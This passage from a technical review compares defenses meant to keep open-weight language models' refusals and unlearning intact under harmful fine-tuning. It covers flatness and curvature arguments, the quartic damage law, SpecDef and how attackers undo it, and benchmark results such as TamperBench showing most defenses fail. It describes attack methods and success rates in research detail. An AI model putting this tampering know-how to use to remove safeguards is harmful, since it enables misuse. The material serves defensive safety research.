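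Nearly all the improvement came from the final step, since Llama2-7B scored 45.8 after ordinary fine-tuning. General damage to the model probably doesn't explain the improvement, because accuracy hardly changed. At least for these models, the attack had stopped close to weights that were much safer and equally good at the task. The recovery was smaller on news classification, where Llama2-7B's harmful score fell from 54.8 to 44.5 and accuracy dropped by 2.7 points.

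Bach, Nguyen-Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Curvature-Aware Safety Restoration In LLMs Fine-Tuning*, reached a similar view by studying ordinary fine-tuning. They compared the loss landscape of Llama-3-8B before and after training on general instructions, within a small grid of weight changes. The landscape changed by 1.46% for harmful content and 20.37% for general text, on a measure based on the correlation between curvature patterns. They conclude that fine-tuning displaces safe behavior without erasing it. The measure cannot fully establish this, because a correlation ignores changes in the overall level of the loss. It would not detect a fall in the loss on harmful content if the landscape kept its shape.

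Their repair uses flatness to limit side effects. It raises the loss on harmful content with the update

$$\Delta = H_{\text{retain}}^{-1} \, \nabla L_{\text{harm}}(w)$$

where $H_{\text{retain}}$ is an approximate Hessian of the loss on examples the model should still handle well. Multiplying by its inverse makes the update larger in directions where that loss is flat and smaller where it is steep. For Llama-3.1-8B, the repair left 3.0% of answers to AdvBench requests harmful, compared with 21.3% for Vaccine.

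Both repairs need harmful examples and, like SAP, work only where a company hosts the fine-tuning.

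## Why fine-tuning can escape a flat region

A safety basin that is wide along random directions can be far narrower along the directions that fine-tuning takes. Suppose refusals depend on only $d$ of the $n$ directions in a model's weight space. A random step of length $r$ moves the weights about $r\sqrt{d/n}$ within those $d$ directions. With $d = 100$ and $n = 7$ billion, a random step has to be about 8,400 times as long as a step entirely within those directions to do the same damage.

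### Along and across the alignment direction

*AsFT* compares how far a model's weights can move in two directions before the model becomes unsafe. The alignment direction is the difference between the weights of a safety-trained model and those of its base model. The harmful direction is the change in weights that fine-tuning on harmful examples produces.

| Model | Tolerance along alignment direction | Tolerance along harmful direction | Ratio |
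|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 0.1287 | 0.0099 | 13 |
| Qwen-2-7B | 0.6594 | 0.0149 | 44 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.3069 | 0.0046 | 67 |

The alignment direction is a generous comparison because moving forward along it adds more of the change that safety training made. Moving backward eventually leads to the unaligned base model, so safety behavior must fail at some point on that side.

*AsFT* goes further and treats everything perpendicular to the alignment direction as potentially harmful. As evidence, it reports that the cosine similarity between the alignment and harmful directions averaged 0.0006, compared with 0.0085 for random directions. But two independent random directions in a space of 7 billion dimensions are normally almost perpendicular, typically with a cosine of about 0.00001, so a value of 0.0006 does not show that a direction is harmful.

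The defense built on this idea penalizes weight movement perpendicular to the alignment direction during a customer's fine-tuning. Almost all movement is perpendicular to any single direction, so the penalty probably acts much like a limit on how far the weights can move. A variant instead uses harmful examples to find the harmful directions and steers the update away from them. Averaged over five dataset sizes, the harmful score was 14.8 after ordinary fine-tuning, 9.0 with the variant and 3.2 with the full penalty, so avoiding the measured harmful directions gave about half of the full penalty's benefit.

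### How curvature bends the path

Harmless fine-tuning also weakens refusals, although there is no obvious reason for it to move the weights along the few directions that refusals depend on. In *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*, Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026) offer an explanation based on the curvature of the fine-tuning loss. They measure damage with the Fisher information matrix $F$, an average of products of the gradients of the model's log-probabilities. $F$ replaces the Hessian in the quadratic estimate from the previous section, so a weight change $\Delta$ does damage of about $\tfrac{1}{2}\Delta^{\top} F \Delta$.

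The argument requires three conditions. Low-rank sensitivity means a few directions, each with curvature of at least $\lambda$, account for nearly all the damage. Initial orthogonality means the fine-tuning gradient $g$ starts out almost perpendicular to those directions. Curvature coupling means the gradient turns toward those directions as the weights move.

In the limit of very small steps, the weights move with velocity $-g$. If $G$ is the Hessian of the fine-tuning loss, the velocity itself changes at the rate $Gg$, so after time $t$ (the learning rate times the number of steps)

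$$w(t) - w(0) = -t\,g + \tfrac{1}{2}t^2\,Gg + O(t^3)$$

Let $P$ project a vector onto the sensitive directions. Initial orthogonality makes $Pg$ negligible, which leaves a drift of about $\tfrac{1}{2}\gamma t^2$, where $\gamma = \|PGg\|$ is the strength of the coupling. The damage is then at least about

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\lambda\left(\tfrac{1}{2}\gamma t^2\right)^2 = \tfrac{1}{8}\lambda\gamma^2 t^4$$

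Springer and colleagues call this a quartic scaling law. (Their formal definition of $\gamma$ already includes the curvature, which their final formula then counts again. The version here counts it once.)

A model with two weights, $a$ and $b$, shows the effect. Suppose refusals depend only on $b$, with damage $50b^2$, and the fine-tuning loss is $-a - ab$. At $a = b = 0$, the gradient points entirely along $a$, so the first step does not change $b$. As $a$ grows, the $-ab$ term causes $b$ to increase, reaching about $t^2/2$ after training time $t$. Between $t = 0.1$ and $t = 0.2$, $b$ rises from 0.005 to 0.02 and the damage rises sixteenfold, from 0.00125 to 0.02.

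Under this law, the time to reach a given level of damage is proportional to $\lambda^{-1/4}$, so flatness delays damage only slightly. Cutting the curvature fivefold multiplies the time by $5^{1/4}$, or about 1.5.

| How damage grows | When | Delay from a fivefold cut in curvature | Cut needed to double the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| $t$ | Steps point in unrelated directions | 5 times | 2-fold |
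| $t^2$ | Steps head steadily into sensitive directions | 2.2 times | 4-fold |
| $t^4$ | Curvature turns the path into them | 1.5 times | 16-fold |

Weakening the coupling helps more, since halving $\gamma$ has the same effect as dividing $\lambda$ by four. But $\gamma$ depends on the fine-tuning loss, which developers don't control if they release the weights.

The quartic law describes harmless fine-tuning. A harmful fine-tuning attack targets the sensitive directions from the start, so the $t^2$ row fits it better. Flatness then delays the damage by a larger factor than it does in harmless fine-tuning, but the damage still arrives sooner.

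### What the law assumes, and what the experiments tested

The proof assumes that the released model gives exactly the intended distribution of answers, although an appendix replaces this with a weaker local condition. It also assumes infinitesimal steps of plain gradient descent, whereas most fine-tuning uses Adam. The loss of safety that Springer and colleagues call "structurally inevitable" is inevitable only for models and tasks that meet the three conditions.

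The proof has a more serious gap. The quadratic estimate of damage has an error of order $t^3$, and at short times $t^3$ is larger than $t^4$. The error could therefore cancel the quartic term early in training, the period the law is supposed to describe. Ruling this out would require a further condition, such as safety being almost unaffected by movement along the initial fine-tuning direction.

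The experiments used Qwen3-1.7B and LLaMA-3.2-3B. Springer and colleagues estimated $F$ from 100 safe answers and found that a few eigenvalues dominated, as low-rank sensitivity requires. A matrix estimated from 100 examples can have at most 100 nonzero eigenvalues, so some of this concentration is automatic.

They then fine-tuned both models on seven datasets and rated the harmfulness of the results from 1 to 5. With full fine-tuning, three ordinary datasets raised LLaMA's rating from 1.11 to between 1.38 and 1.77. Bad medical advice raised it to 3.65, risky financial advice to 3.82 and openly harmful answers to 4.51. The researchers also computed $\Delta^{\top} F \Delta$ for each weight change $\Delta$, and this score was generally higher for datasets that raised the harmfulness rating more. One exception was a set of 100 Alpaca examples that other researchers had picked because they weaken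 refusals, which raised LLaMA's rating to 3.70 although its score did not clearly stand out from those of the ordinary datasets.

With LoRA, the score did not clearly track harmfulness, and two of the ordinary datasets left LLaMA's rating at 1.10. The experiments support the idea that a few directions matter most for safety, but Springer and colleagues did not test whether damage grows as $t^4$. They also did not measure $\gamma$, which would have taken too much computation.

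### When the model still recognizes harm but complies

Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Routing Breaks*, looked for where in the network harmless fine-tuning damages safety behavior. They gave Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B extra refusal training until neither complied with any harmful request in a test set. Then they fine-tuned the models on harmless Alpaca instructions. The table shows the percentage of harmful requests the models complied with afterwards. ASAM is a variant of SAM, used here during the harmless fine-tuning, not during safety training.

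| Model, number of safety examples | 100 examples: full | 100: LoRA | 100: ASAM | 5,000 examples: full | 5,000: LoRA | 5,000: ASAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, 256 | 85.7 | 24.5 | 77.6 | 74.8 | 58.8 | 67.3 |
| Llama, 10,000 | 59.6 | 11.0 | 42.1 | 67.6 | 31.2 | 49.4 |
| Qwen, 256 | 72.4 | 0.1 | 18.7 | 69.4 | 21.2 | 52.1 |
| Qwen, 10,000 | 67.5 | 2.5 | 24.5 | 57.6 | 16.7 | 34.2 |

ASAM helped Qwen a good deal after 100 examples but helped Llama much less, and most of the benefit to Qwen was gone by 5,000 examples. LoRA did better throughout. Full fine-tuning on 100 examples also cut MMLU accuracy from 66% to 52% for the Llama model with 256 safety examples, so it damaged other abilities as well as refusals.

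Fine-tuning the same Llama model on the 100 harmless examples whose gradients conflicted least with safety still raised the success rate to at least 54%, compared with 83% for a random selection. This is consistent with the claim that an update can start out harmless and turn harmful later, but it doesn't show that curvature was the reason.

Guo and colleagues also measured sharpness as the largest eigenvalue of a Fisher matrix computed on refusals. Safety training had lowered this sharpness about a hundredfold in most layers, yet refusals still collapsed under fine-tuning. After fine-tuning on 100 examples, sharpness in one of the last layer's weight matrices rose 11.2-fold when computed on refusals but only 1.2-fold when computed on science questions.

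Some of the initial flattening may only reflect rising confidence, which also shrank SAM's penalty in the earlier two-answer model. The Fisher matrix squares the gradient of the safety loss, so raising the two-answer model's probability of refusing from 0.90 to 0.99 makes it look a hundred times flatter. Falling confidence could likewise explain some of the later sharpening, but it should sharpen every layer, and the middle layers kept getting flatter.

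Guo and colleagues converted the hidden state at each layer of the fine-tuned Llama model directly into word probabilities to see what the model still represented. The signal for refusal words still rose through the middle and late layers, but the signal for compliant words rose earlier and ended higher. They conclude that the model keeps its safety-relevant representations but loses the "routing" from them to a refusal.

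Safety behavior was easy to restore, which supports this. Ten safety examples brought the success rate back to 0% after fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples, and 50 were enough after fine-tuning on 5,000. For the Llama model with 10,000 safety examples, starting the answer with "I'm sorry" lowered the success rate from 59.6% to 2.1% without changing the weights. The second result is weaker evidence, since the same opening might make a model refuse harmless requests too.

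When Guo and colleagues copied the original model's hidden state after the last layer into the fine-tuned model, they restored 96.9% of the original preference for refusal words over compliant ones. This shows less than it seems to, because only a normalization step and the output matrix come after that point, so the copy was almost certain to restore the original output. Lee and colleagues, who attacked their models with harmful data, could restore refusals by patching from about the middle layers onward. They patched throughout the answer, while Guo and colleagues patched only its first position, which may be why earlier layers appeared to matter less in Guo's experiment.

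If the routing account is right, a model's middle layers can stay mostly unchanged while its refusals fail, so measuring hidden-state drift in those layers would miss the problem. Defenses that stabilize hidden states would also have to protect the last layers. T-Vaccine seldom selects those layers, and Jermyn advised keeping LAT's adversary out of them. Vaccine does perturb them, but a single limit on the size of its perturbation covers all layers together. Vaccine's basic reasoning still holds, because the final hidden state had changed and restoring the original brought back the refusal signal. The open problem is how to make a model tolerate shifts so close to its output.

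### Curvature and the attacker's learning rate

Flatness may also make the attacker's optimization easier. On a loss whose steepest direction has curvature $\kappa$, plain gradient descent diverges at learning rates above $2/\kappa$. Cutting the curvature fivefold therefore allows a learning rate five times as high. Under the quartic law, the same cut multiplies the time needed to reach a given level of damage by 1.5, so an attacker who used the higher rate would need only $1.5/5 = 0.3$ times as many steps. For this reason, Rosati and colleagues think flattening the landscape alone is unlikely to slow an attacker.

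The objection applies most directly to unlearning, where Fan and colleagues assume that the attacker's loss is the negative of the defender's, so the two have curvature of equal magnitude. In refusal training, SAM flattens the safety loss, while the attacker's learning rate depends on the curvature of the harmful loss. Adam also rescales its steps, so $2/\kappa$ is only a rough guide to the learning rate in most real attacks.

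Rosati and colleagues therefore raise the curvature instead. Their method, SpecDef, multiplies the largest singular values of a few weight matrices by a large factor and compensates elsewhere so the model's outputs stay the same. Training then diverges at ordinary learning rates, and rates low enough to be stable produce updates too small to have any effect.

On Llama-3.1-8B, a factor of 10,000 made every relearning run diverge at all five learning rates tested. Fine-tuning on harmful answers required a factor of a million to diverge in every run. Benchmark scores before fine-tuning changed by no more than about one point. A factor that is too small can make harmful fine-tuning faster. At the lowest learning rate, a factor of 1,000 cut the number of steps needed from 293 to about 33, though it also damaged the model in at least one run. SpecDef also blocks harmless fine-tuning, which removes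 one of the main reasons to release weights.

An attacker who knows about the method can provably restore fast training by using a larger model. The size needed to reduce the factor to its nth root grows only linearly with n. In a test on a model with 360 million parameters and a factor of 10 million, undoing the defense raised memory use from 1.6 to 9.3 GB and the time per step from 2.7 to 7.5 seconds. Rosati and colleagues prove, under fairly general assumptions, that attackers can do the same to any method that slows training by raising curvature without bound. They recommend such methods for preventing accidental loss of safety, but do not consider them secure against a capable adversary.

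They doubt that flatness helps, with one exception: reducing curvature only in the directions an attacker needs might help if other directions stay steep. Take the loss $\tfrac{1}{2}(100a^2 + 0.01b^2)$, where the attacker has to reduce $b$. The steep direction $a$ limits the learning rate to 0.02. At a rate of 0.01, each step shrinks $b$ by a ten-thousandth of its value, so halving it takes about 7,000 steps. If both directions had a curvature of 0.01, a single step at a rate of 100 would bring $b$ to zero.

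Rosati and colleagues suspect that several existing defenses work this way. The singular values of the defended models' weights were close to those of the original model, so these defenses had not raised curvature broadly. In runs where RepNoise, NPO and GradDiff resisted the attack, the gradients became small and the loss stopped falling. But the researchers found this flatness easy to remove, so it is no more secure than added curvature.

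### The same function can be sharp or flat

SpecDef can change the curvature without changing the outputs because sharpness depends on how the weights express a function. *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets* (Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues, 2017) used this fact to challenge the idea that flat minima generalize better. In a two-layer network with ReLU activations, which set negative values to zero, multiplying the first layer's weights by a positive number and dividing the second layer's by the same number leaves every output unchanged.

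With one weight in each layer, an input of 1 and a target of 1, the loss is

$$L = \tfrac{1}{2}(w_1 w_2 - 1)^2$$

for positive weights. Both $(1, 1)$ and $(10, 0.1)$ are minima, and they compute the same function. At any minimum, the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian is $w_1^2 + w_2^2$, which is 2 for the first and about 100 for the second. Within a radius of 0.1, the worst-case rise in loss is about 0.01 for the first and 0.5 for the second, so SAM would strongly prefer one of two identical models.

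Dinh and colleagues prove that rescaling can make the largest eigenvalue arbitrarily large at any minimum where the Hessian is not zero. Measuring flatness by the volume of the low-loss region doesn't help, because that volume is infinite for every minimum in such a network. Depth can also change sharpness without changing the function. *Deep linear networks for regression are implicitly regularized towards flat minima* (2024) gives the example of $L$ weights that all equal one. Their product is one for every $L$, but the sharpness is $L - 1$.

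*ASAM* (2021) answers the objection by measuring each perturbation relative to the size of the weight it changes:

$$\max_{\|\epsilon / |w|\| \le \rho} L(w + \epsilon)$$

The division is separate for each weight, so larger weights can move farther and the ball becomes an ellipsoid, as *SAMSON* (2022) explains. In the example, relative changes of $e_1$ and $e_2$ turn the product into $(1 + e_1)(1 + e_2)$ at both minima, so the minima are equally sharp. Peng and colleagues made a similar correction when they scaled each layer's random direction to the length of that layer's weights.

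The ordinary measure of sharpness is still relevant to fine-tuning. Although rescaling the weights does not affect how well a model generalizes, it changes how the model responds to a given learning rate, because the optimizer updates the weights themselves. The same training step would therefore have very different effects at the two minima above. The objection does matter when comparing models, since one may look flatter only because of how its weights are scaled. It also means that an open-weight model's sharpness can change after the developer measures it, because anyone with the weights can rescale them.

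Correcting for scale does not make sharpness a reliable predictor, even of generalization. *A Modern Look at the Relationship between Sharpness and Generalization* (Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues, 2023) studied mostly transformers, the architecture behind language models, and found that sharpness tracked training settings such as the learning rate better than it tracked generalization. In several cases, sharper models did better on data unlike their training data. *A Function-Centric Perspective on Flat and Sharp Minima* (2025) reports that SAM can improve a model while leaving it at a sharper minimum. Measuring flatness therefore cannot replace fine-tuning the defended model to see whether its safety behavior survives.

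## Measured side by side: which defenses survive fine-tuning

Most of the results so far come from the developers of the defense being tested, who chose the model, the attack and the measure of success. Testing several defenses against the same attacks gives a better idea of which ones survive fine-tuning.

### Vaccine and Booster in one experiment

Akram and colleagues compared the two families on Llama-2-7B. They trained one model with Vaccine's shifts to the hidden states, one with Booster's penalty on simulated weight updates, and one with both, which they call VaccineBooster. They then fine-tuned each model on harmful examples and asked it ten harmful questions. All three models had refused every question before this fine-tuning.

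The moderation score in the table comes from an OpenAI tool that rates text from 0 to 1 in several categories of harm. The score is the average of each answer's highest rating across the ten answers, so lower is safer.

| Safety training | Refusals after attack | Moderation score |
|---|---|---|
| Embedding perturbation (Vaccine) | 3 of 10 | 0.411 |
| Weight-level attenuation (Booster) | 5 of 10 | 0.401 |
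| Both, first run | 2 of 10 | 0.315 |
| Both, second run | 4 of 10 | 0.329 |

The combined model gave the least harmful answers but refused least often in its first run, while Booster on its own kept the most refusals. Akram and colleagues suggest that perturbing hidden states mainly makes answers less harmful, whereas the weight-level penalty mainly preserves refusals. They present this as an observed pattern, not an established effect.

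The experiment is too small to show more than that. With ten questions, a measured refusal rate of 50% is compatible with a true rate anywhere from 24% to 76%. If Booster and the combination were equally good, a gap as large as five refusals to two would still appear about a third of the time. Akram and colleagues estimate that they would need about 40 questions per model to distinguish 50% from 20%, and several hundred to distinguish 50% from 40%.

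They also trained each model only once and did not fix the random seed for training or sampling answers. The combination is the only defense they ran twice with the same settings, and its refusals rose from two to four. That difference is as large as the one between Vaccine and Booster. The moderation score changed by only 0.014 between the two runs, so it may be more stable, but one repeat isn't enough to tell.

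There was no undefended model either. All three defenses might have done much better than ordinary safety training, or no better at all.

Akram and colleagues also gave Booster's penalty a much smaller weight than its developers did ($\lambda = 0.001$ versus 5, with the same step length). In the original Booster tests, even a weight of 0.1 hardly lowered the harmful score. The "Booster" model in this comparison may therefore have been close to ordinary safety training, and the combined model close to Vaccine alone. If so, most of the gap between 0.411 and 0.315 would have to be due to chance.

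The Vaccine part of this experiment used larger shifts than the original method. Vaccine caps the combined length of the shifts across all layers at $\rho$, but the formula used here gives every attention layer a shift of length $\rho$. With $\rho = 2$ and 32 layers, the combined length is $2\sqrt{32} \approx 11$.

Raising $\rho$ from 2 to 4 in the combined model lowered the moderation score from 0.329 to 0.221, the clearest trend in the data. Training against larger shifts may therefore make a model's answers less harmful after an attack. But gibberish would also get a low score, and Akram and colleagues did not measure general ability.

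Akram and colleagues also report a score that counts harmful keywords. The score fell after the attack for two of the three models, but refusals often contain words such as "harmful" and "illegal", so a model can lower its score by refusing less. They point out this flaw and rely on the moderation score instead.

### Tuned attacks on 21 models

A defense can look strong because the attack against it was badly tuned. To reduce this risk, Hossain and colleagues built an automated search into TamperBench that tried 40 configurations of each fine-tuning attack on each model. They then kept the most harmful result within their 10% limit on lost MMLU-Pro accuracy.

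The comparison covered 21 open-weight models of up to 8 billion parameters, tested with nine kinds of attack. Six attacks fine-tuned the model on harmful answers, and two fine-tuned it on harmless text. The ninth left the weights unchanged and optimized vectors that the model received along with the prompt.

Every model's StrongREJECT score rose above 0.74 under at least one attack. For undefended models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, the worst-case score was between 0.86 and 0.90. Larger models were no safer in a limited follow-up test, where Llama-3-70B-Instruct scored 0.93 after harmful LoRA fine-tuning and the 8B version scored 0.83.

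A lower score does not always mean that more refusals survived fine-tuning. After the malicious attacks, the smallest Qwen3 base model averaged 0.76 and the 8B version averaged 0.84, but they refused about equally often (12% and 10%). The small model scored lower mainly because its harmful answers were less specific and less convincing.

Five of the 21 models were defended versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct that the defenses' developers had released, including models with LAT, circuit breaking and TAR. LAT and circuit breaking did not make refusals more durable. After the malicious attacks, the models with these two defenses refused about as often as the undefended model, which refused 10% of the time. Both were still useful because they had kept most of their general ability.

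TAR made refusals more durable. Its model still refused 38% of the time, and its worst-case score was 0.76, compared with 0.88 without a defense. However, it scored only 18% on MMLU-Pro before any attack, while the undefended model scored about 45%. Guessing on the ten-option questions would score about 10%. Part of the loss was due to formatting, because the model often wrote out an answer without the required letter. With a grader that accepted such answers, it still scored only 24%.

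This makes TAR's result hard to compare with the others. TamperBench measures the permitted 10% loss from each model's own starting point, so an attack on TAR can count as preserving ability even though the model answers fewer than one in five questions correctly. StrongREJECT does not check whether a harmful answer is correct, so a damaged model could get a high score for instructions that would not work.

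### Retraining the defenses, and tuning Booster

Hossain and colleagues also applied seven defenses themselves to each of Llama-3-8B, Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B. They took the settings from the original papers and ran the same search for strong attacks. The table combines these results with those for the released models.

| Defense | After malicious attacks | MMLU-Pro before any attack |
|---|---|---|
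| LAT, released model | Refusals about as rare as without a defense | At least 40%, from about 45% |
| Circuit breaking, released model | Refusals about as rare as without a defense | At least 40%, from about 45% |
| TAR, released model | Worst-case score 0.76, from 0.88 | 18%, from about 45% |
| Targeted Vaccine, retrained | Average score at least 0.70 on the Llama models | 7–9% on the Llama models, from 38–46% |
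| Booster, retrained | Average score within 0.04 of no defense on Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B | 14 points lower on Llama-3-8B-Instruct |

Hossain and colleagues retrained TAR and found that it lowered the average score from 0.85 to 0.79 on Llama-3-8B-Instruct and had no effect on the other two models.

Targeted Vaccine did the most damage for the least benefit. The Llama models it produced usually copied one of the worked examples in the test prompt, stopped before answering, or answered wrongly. The original experiments would not have revealed this, because they measured accuracy on the customer's task after fine-tuning. If fine-tuning repaired the damage for a hosted customer's task, that customer might never notice it, but anyone who used the released model directly would.

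Booster's failure probably does not come from a faulty implementation. In a separate check on Llama-2-7B, the same code cut the StrongREJECT score after a LoRA attack from 0.18 without the defense to 0.03 with it. That attack was mild, however, as the low undefended score shows.

Hossain and colleagues then tested whether Booster would do better when tuned for the kind of attack it was meant to stop. They made the LoRA attack much shorter, used only a small share of harmful data, and searched for the defense settings that best resisted it. The score after the weakened attack had been 0.56 for both Qwen3-8B and Llama-3-8B. With the tuned settings, Booster cut it to 0.07 for Qwen3-8B but only to 0.41 for Llama-3-8B. They searched again for the best weakened attack on each defended model, so the 0.07 does not just reflect resistance to one fixed configuration.

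At full strength, the LoRA attack still raised the score to at least 0.82 in every case, even when the researchers had tuned the defense. This fits Booster's original tests, where its protection shrank as the customer uploaded more data. The tuned version could help a hosting company whose customers upload a few harmful examples by mistake, but it would not stop someone who downloads the weights and trains only on harmful data.

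Tuning also reduced the loss of ability. Booster lowered Llama-3-8B-Instruct's MMLU-Pro score by 8 points with the tuned settings and by 14 with the original ones. Some of the poor results in TamperBench may therefore reflect settings that suited an older model, although neither Booster nor a simplified version of TAR withstood the strong attack even after tuning.

Neither set of models in TamperBench included a SAM-based defense, the original version of Vaccine, or Antibody. The best independent evidence on SAM comes from unlearning.

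### Counting the steps until knowledge returns

Rosati and colleagues measured how quickly fine-tuning brought back suppressed biology knowledge. They trained each unlearned model on multiple-choice questions from WMDP and tested it on held-out questions. They stopped training when accuracy passed 60% or after 510 steps, and averaged three runs.

The table shows how many steps the models took to pass 60% accuracy. At the lowest learning rate, most never did, so the column for that rate also gives their final accuracy.

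| Model | Accuracy before | $10^{-6}$: steps, final accuracy | $5 \times 10^{-6}$: steps | $10^{-5}$: steps | $3 \times 10^{-5}$: steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No unlearning | 48% | 93, 61% | 30 | 20 | 10 |
| Circuit breaking | 25% | 300, 60% | 33 | 23 | 23 |
| RMU | 26% | 510, 56% | 40 | 30 | 23 |
| NPO | 28% | 510, 51% | 66 | 40 | 46 |
| NPO + SAM | 28% | 510, 46% | 73 | 43 | 63 |
| TAR | 29% | 510, 31% | 126 | 66 | 66 |
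| GradDiff | 23% | 510, 44% | 223 | 70 | 50 |

The baseline model, without unlearning, started at 48% and took 20 steps at a learning rate of $10^{-5}$ to reach 60%. Circuit breaking had suppressed the knowledge well, but it added only about three steps to the training an attacker needed to reach 60%.

TAR added about 46 steps, the most of any defense designed to resist an attack. But GradDiff, an ordinary unlearning method that does not simulate an attacker, added slightly more at the same learning rate. GradDiff's runs varied considerably, so the two are about equal. TAR's resistance at this rate is therefore weak evidence that simulating attacks helped.

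Some differences between methods could also come from different base models, because Rosati and colleagues downloaded models that other groups had trained. They give the base model for all of them as Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct in one place and Llama-3-8B-Instruct in another. They also credit the NPO models to Fan and colleagues, whose biology experiments used Zephyr-7B. This uncertainty matters less when comparing NPO with and without SAM, since both versions came from the same group and started at almost the same accuracy.

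At $10^{-5}$, SAM delayed relearning from 40 steps to 43. The step counts suggest that testing occurred every ten steps. If so, an average of 43 over three runs means that two runs passed 60% at step 40 and one at step 50, so the whole difference would come from one run passing one test later.

This seems to contradict the original SAM experiment, in which SAM clearly improved resistance. The attacks' different sizes probably explain most of the disagreement. In the original experiment, the accuracy gap between NPO with and without SAM shrank from 13 points after 20 examples to 11 after 40 and 8 after 60. By step 40, the attack by Rosati and colleagues had used about 240 examples. If the gap kept shrinking, little of it would be left by then.

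The variety of the attacker's data may also matter. In the original experiment, SAM had its largest advantage when the attack repeated the same 20 examples three times. Rosati and colleagues used about 1,000 different questions in the same format as the test. Their attack could restore what a model had known, but it could also teach the model how to answer such questions, which SAM was not designed to prevent.

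The two experiments also used different measures. Fan and colleagues compared accuracy after a fixed amount of relearning, when one defense might still be limiting it, while Rosati and colleagues recorded when accuracy passed a threshold. One defense can keep accuracy lower than another does during the first few steps, even if accuracy passes the threshold at nearly the same time under both.

The lowest learning rate, $10^{-6}$, is closer to the conditions in which SAM first did well. Neither version of NPO reached 60% in 510 steps at that rate, and accuracy ended at 46% with SAM and 51% without it. SAM therefore seems to limit what an attacker gains from a few examples or very gentle fine-tuning, but it adds almost no steps at a learning rate that works well for the attacker. At $3 \times 10^{-5}$ the average gap was larger, 63 steps to 46, but individual runs varied too much to make it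 convincing.

Filtering the pretraining data, tested in *Deep Ignorance*, resisted fine-tuning longer than every method in the table. At a learning rate of $10^{-5}$, the filtered model had reached only 48% after 510 steps, and at $3 \times 10^{-5}$ it took 126 steps to pass 60%. This may be partly because the model learns more slowly in general, since even its unfiltered version did not learn effectively at rates below $10^{-5}$.

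Rosati and colleagues also ran a smaller test on refusals. They fine-tuned models on harmful answers until more than 60% of the models' responses were harmful. Besides TAR, they tested RepNoise, which trains the hidden states for harmful material to resemble random noise.

| Model | $10^{-6}$: steps, final harmful share | $10^{-5}$: steps | $3 \times 10^{-5}$: steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| No added defense | 293, 62% | 63 | 40 |
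| TAR | 2,597, 58% | 76 | 46 |
| RepNoise | 2,597, 10% | 130 | 63 |

RepNoise, which acts on hidden states, did better for refusal than TAR, which simulates weight updates. TAR did better for unlearning, where an attacker using a learning rate of $10^{-5}$ needed 66 steps to break it and only 30 to break RepNoise. This is a reason not to rank the two families on unlearning results alone. The refusal models also came from different developers, so their base models may have differed. An attacker who raised the learning rate from $10^{-6}$ to $10^{-5}$ needed at most 130 steps to break either defense.

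### Whether resisting hidden-state attacks predicts resisting fine-tuning

If models that resist changes to their hidden states also resisted fine-tuning, developers could use the first kind of resistance to test for the second, and training methods such as Vaccine and LAT would have a stronger justification. Che and colleagues collected relevant data by attacking 65 versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct from which they or others had tried to remove hazardous biology knowledge. Sixty-four were snapshots, eight from each of eight unlearning methods, and the other was a TAR model released by TAR's developers.

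The comparison used 11 attacks on each model. Five changed only the prompt, two shifted hidden states or token embeddings, and one removed some of the weights. The other three were forms of fine-tuning, one of them on harmless text.

The table gives accuracy on the WMDP biology questions for the best snapshot from each of several methods. Tampering covers every attack that changes hidden states or weights. The last column shows the quality of the model's written answers, from 0 to 1.

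| Method | Before attack | Best prompt attack | Best tampering attack | Answer quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No unlearning | 70% | 75% | 71% | 0.78 |
| Circuit breaking | 26% | 28% | 66% | 0.76 |
| RepNoise | 29% | 30% | 65% | 0.71 |
| RMU | 26% | 34% | 57% | 0.68 |
| RMU + LAT | 32% | 39% | 64% | 0.71 |
| GradDiff | 25% | 27% | 67% | 0.13 |
| TAR | 28% | 29% | 36% | 0.12 |

Resistance to prompts was a poor guide to resistance to tampering. The best prompt attack raised accuracy by only 2 points for circuit breaking, while the best tampering attack raised it by 40. For six of the eight methods, a single fine-tuning step was enough to restore more than 25 points. TAR held up far better, but its model often failed to write fluent text. (Che and colleagues describe their fine-tuning attacks as lasting at most 16 steps, although an appendix lists some of up to 50.)

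The attacks can be compared for similarity by how much each raised accuracy across the 65 models. The effects of the prompt attacks were strongly correlated (0.78 to 0.97), so a model that resisted one usually resisted the others. Correlations among the tampering attacks were more varied and generally weaker. Attacks on hidden states tended to succeed on the same models as prompt attacks.

A principal component analysis, which looks for a few underlying patterns in data, supported the same conclusion. Three patterns accounted for 89% of the variation between models, so the 11 attacks are far from independent. But the strongest pattern separated the two kinds of harmful fine-tuning from all the other attacks, including those on hidden states. A model's resistance to hidden-state attacks therefore seems to predict its resistance to jailbreaks better than its resistance to fine-tuning.

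This is a fairly demanding test of the link between the two spaces. The hidden-state attack had to find one shift that worked for every question, whereas the adversary in LAT can choose a new one for each prompt. A shared shift is closer to what a weight change produces, so it should have predicted fine-tuning better than separate shifts would.

TamperBench gives a similar result for refusals. Optimizing vectors alongside the prompt raised harmfulness comparatively little in models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, while fine-tuning removed nearly all refusals from the same models. A developer who tested only the vector attack could have concluded that the models were fairly safe.

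However, the data from Che and colleagues cannot rule out a useful connection. Nearly every method failed badly under fine-tuning, so there was little variation in resistance for any other test to predict. TAR was the clear exception, but the component analysis weighted each model by how well it had forgotten the biology while keeping its other abilities. TAR scored 0.09 out of 1 on that measure and circuit breaking scored 0.96, so the models that resisted fine-tuning best hardly affected the result. All 65 models also came from one base model, and snapshots of the same method are not independent.

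A correlation between attacks also does not show what happens when a developer trains against one of them. Adding LAT to RMU tested this more directly and brought no benefit here. Casper (2025), who worked on both LAT and this study, said in the talk *Powering up AI Capability Evaluations with Model Tampering Attacks* that LAT had improved results without solving the problem. Casper said the best defenses at the time could resist "something like dozens of fine-tuning examples."
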